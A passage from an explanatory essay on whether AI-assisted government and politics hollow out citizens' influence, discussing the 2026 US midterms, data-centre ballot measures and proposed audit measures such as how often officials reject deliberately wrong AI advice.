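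That limit protects the public's right to decide, but it doesn't guarantee that officials will listen. A council could host an excellent discussion among 50,000 people and then ignore it. Earlier experiments suggest that this would frustrate participants. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, adds that most current platforms offer improved surveys rather than real deliberation. On such platforms, people could take part more often without ever arguing over a proposal or helping to write one.

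### AI in the November 2026 midterms

About 49 per cent of eligible Americans voted in the November 2026 congressional elections, the second-highest midterm turnout in more than a century, according to Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats' Blue Wave* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea that AI is making people give up on politics. Donald Trump, the economy and the war in Iran gave people reasons to vote, so little of the turnout can be attributed to AI, but the growing use of AI did not keep large numbers of people from voting.

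In 40 of 41 local ballot measures, voters also sided against developing the data centres that run AI systems, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Five Ohio towns, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Republican and Democratic areas voted in much the same way.

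AI probably decided few votes for candidates. In a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, only 1 per cent of respondents named it as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest figure for any issue. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The two results are compatible because a voter can care about many issues but name only one as decisive. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role and thinks opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

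Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one use of AI. People in the British experiment on AI in government reported a similar loss of control, but here the feeling seems to have coincided with voting. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, likewise connect AI to a wider belief that government serves the wealthy.

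The midterms are good evidence against simple apathy, but weaker evidence against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that participation could continue while its effect shrinks. A better test is whether these votes change policy. Early signs suggest they may. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned American data centre capacity. However, a data centre is a large building that needs local permission and is visible to its neighbours. A model that drafts regulations or sorts benefit claims is a less obvious target for voters, and no ballot was held on one.

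### Measures that would reveal empty participation

Counting voters or consultation responses cannot show whether participation has any influence. For consultations, a better test would be to compare officials' provisional decisions with their final ones. If 3 out of 100 decisions changed, and only in wording, the consultations would have had almost no influence. Existing figures mostly count adopted recommendations instead.

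Knowing how often officials depart from AI advice would also help, but a single figure can be misleading. Suppose two officials each review advice from a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

| | Rejects wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Rejects advice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Official B | 3% | 2% | 2.0% |

Official B departs from the advice more often but hardly notices when the advice is wrong. A better measure is the difference between the first two columns, which is 59 points for A and 1 point for B. An auditor could calculate it by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations and correcting the results before they affected anyone. Researchers have studied how officials respond to software in bail decisions and child neglect cases, but governments do not appear to publish such figures routinely. The test also covers only errors that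 an auditor can define in advance, so it would not show that the minister's three options had left out the one her voters wanted.

To test whether voters still have influence, researchers could examine whether decisions change when a new government takes office with different promises. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017) have already tracked more than 20,000 election pledges in 12 countries and recorded which ones governments fulfilled. Researchers could extend this work to the settings of automated systems, such as the threshold for investigating a benefit claim, if governments kept and released the old settings. If thresholds stayed the same after every election, despite promises to change them, voters would have reason to doubt their influence.

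A study of whether AI-run government reduces citizens' influence needs a baseline from before AI, since that influence may already have been low. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002. They reported that average citizens' views had almost no effect on policy after controlling for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. But average citizens would still have little influence if policy followed their views only when richer people shared them.

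| Measure | What would suggest empty participation | Data that exist |
|---|---|---|
| How often public input changes a decision | Provisional and final decisions almost never differ | Adoption rates for citizens' panels and local proposals, but few records of earlier intentions |
| How often officials reject wrong AI advice | They accept wrong advice as readily as right advice | Experiments and studies of a few offices |
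| How much decisions change after an election | Promised changes never reach the systems that apply policy | Records of election pledges, but little on software settings |
| How long a department could work without its AI system | Payments or services stop within days | Little public data, and a rehearsal would provide it |
| Whether people think government listens | Belief in influence stays high while the other measures fall | Long-running surveys of external efficacy |

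The last measure is not enough on its own, because people can misjudge their influence. Those who believe that nobody listens may underestimate it, and those who receive prompt, courteous replies written by a language model may overestimate it.
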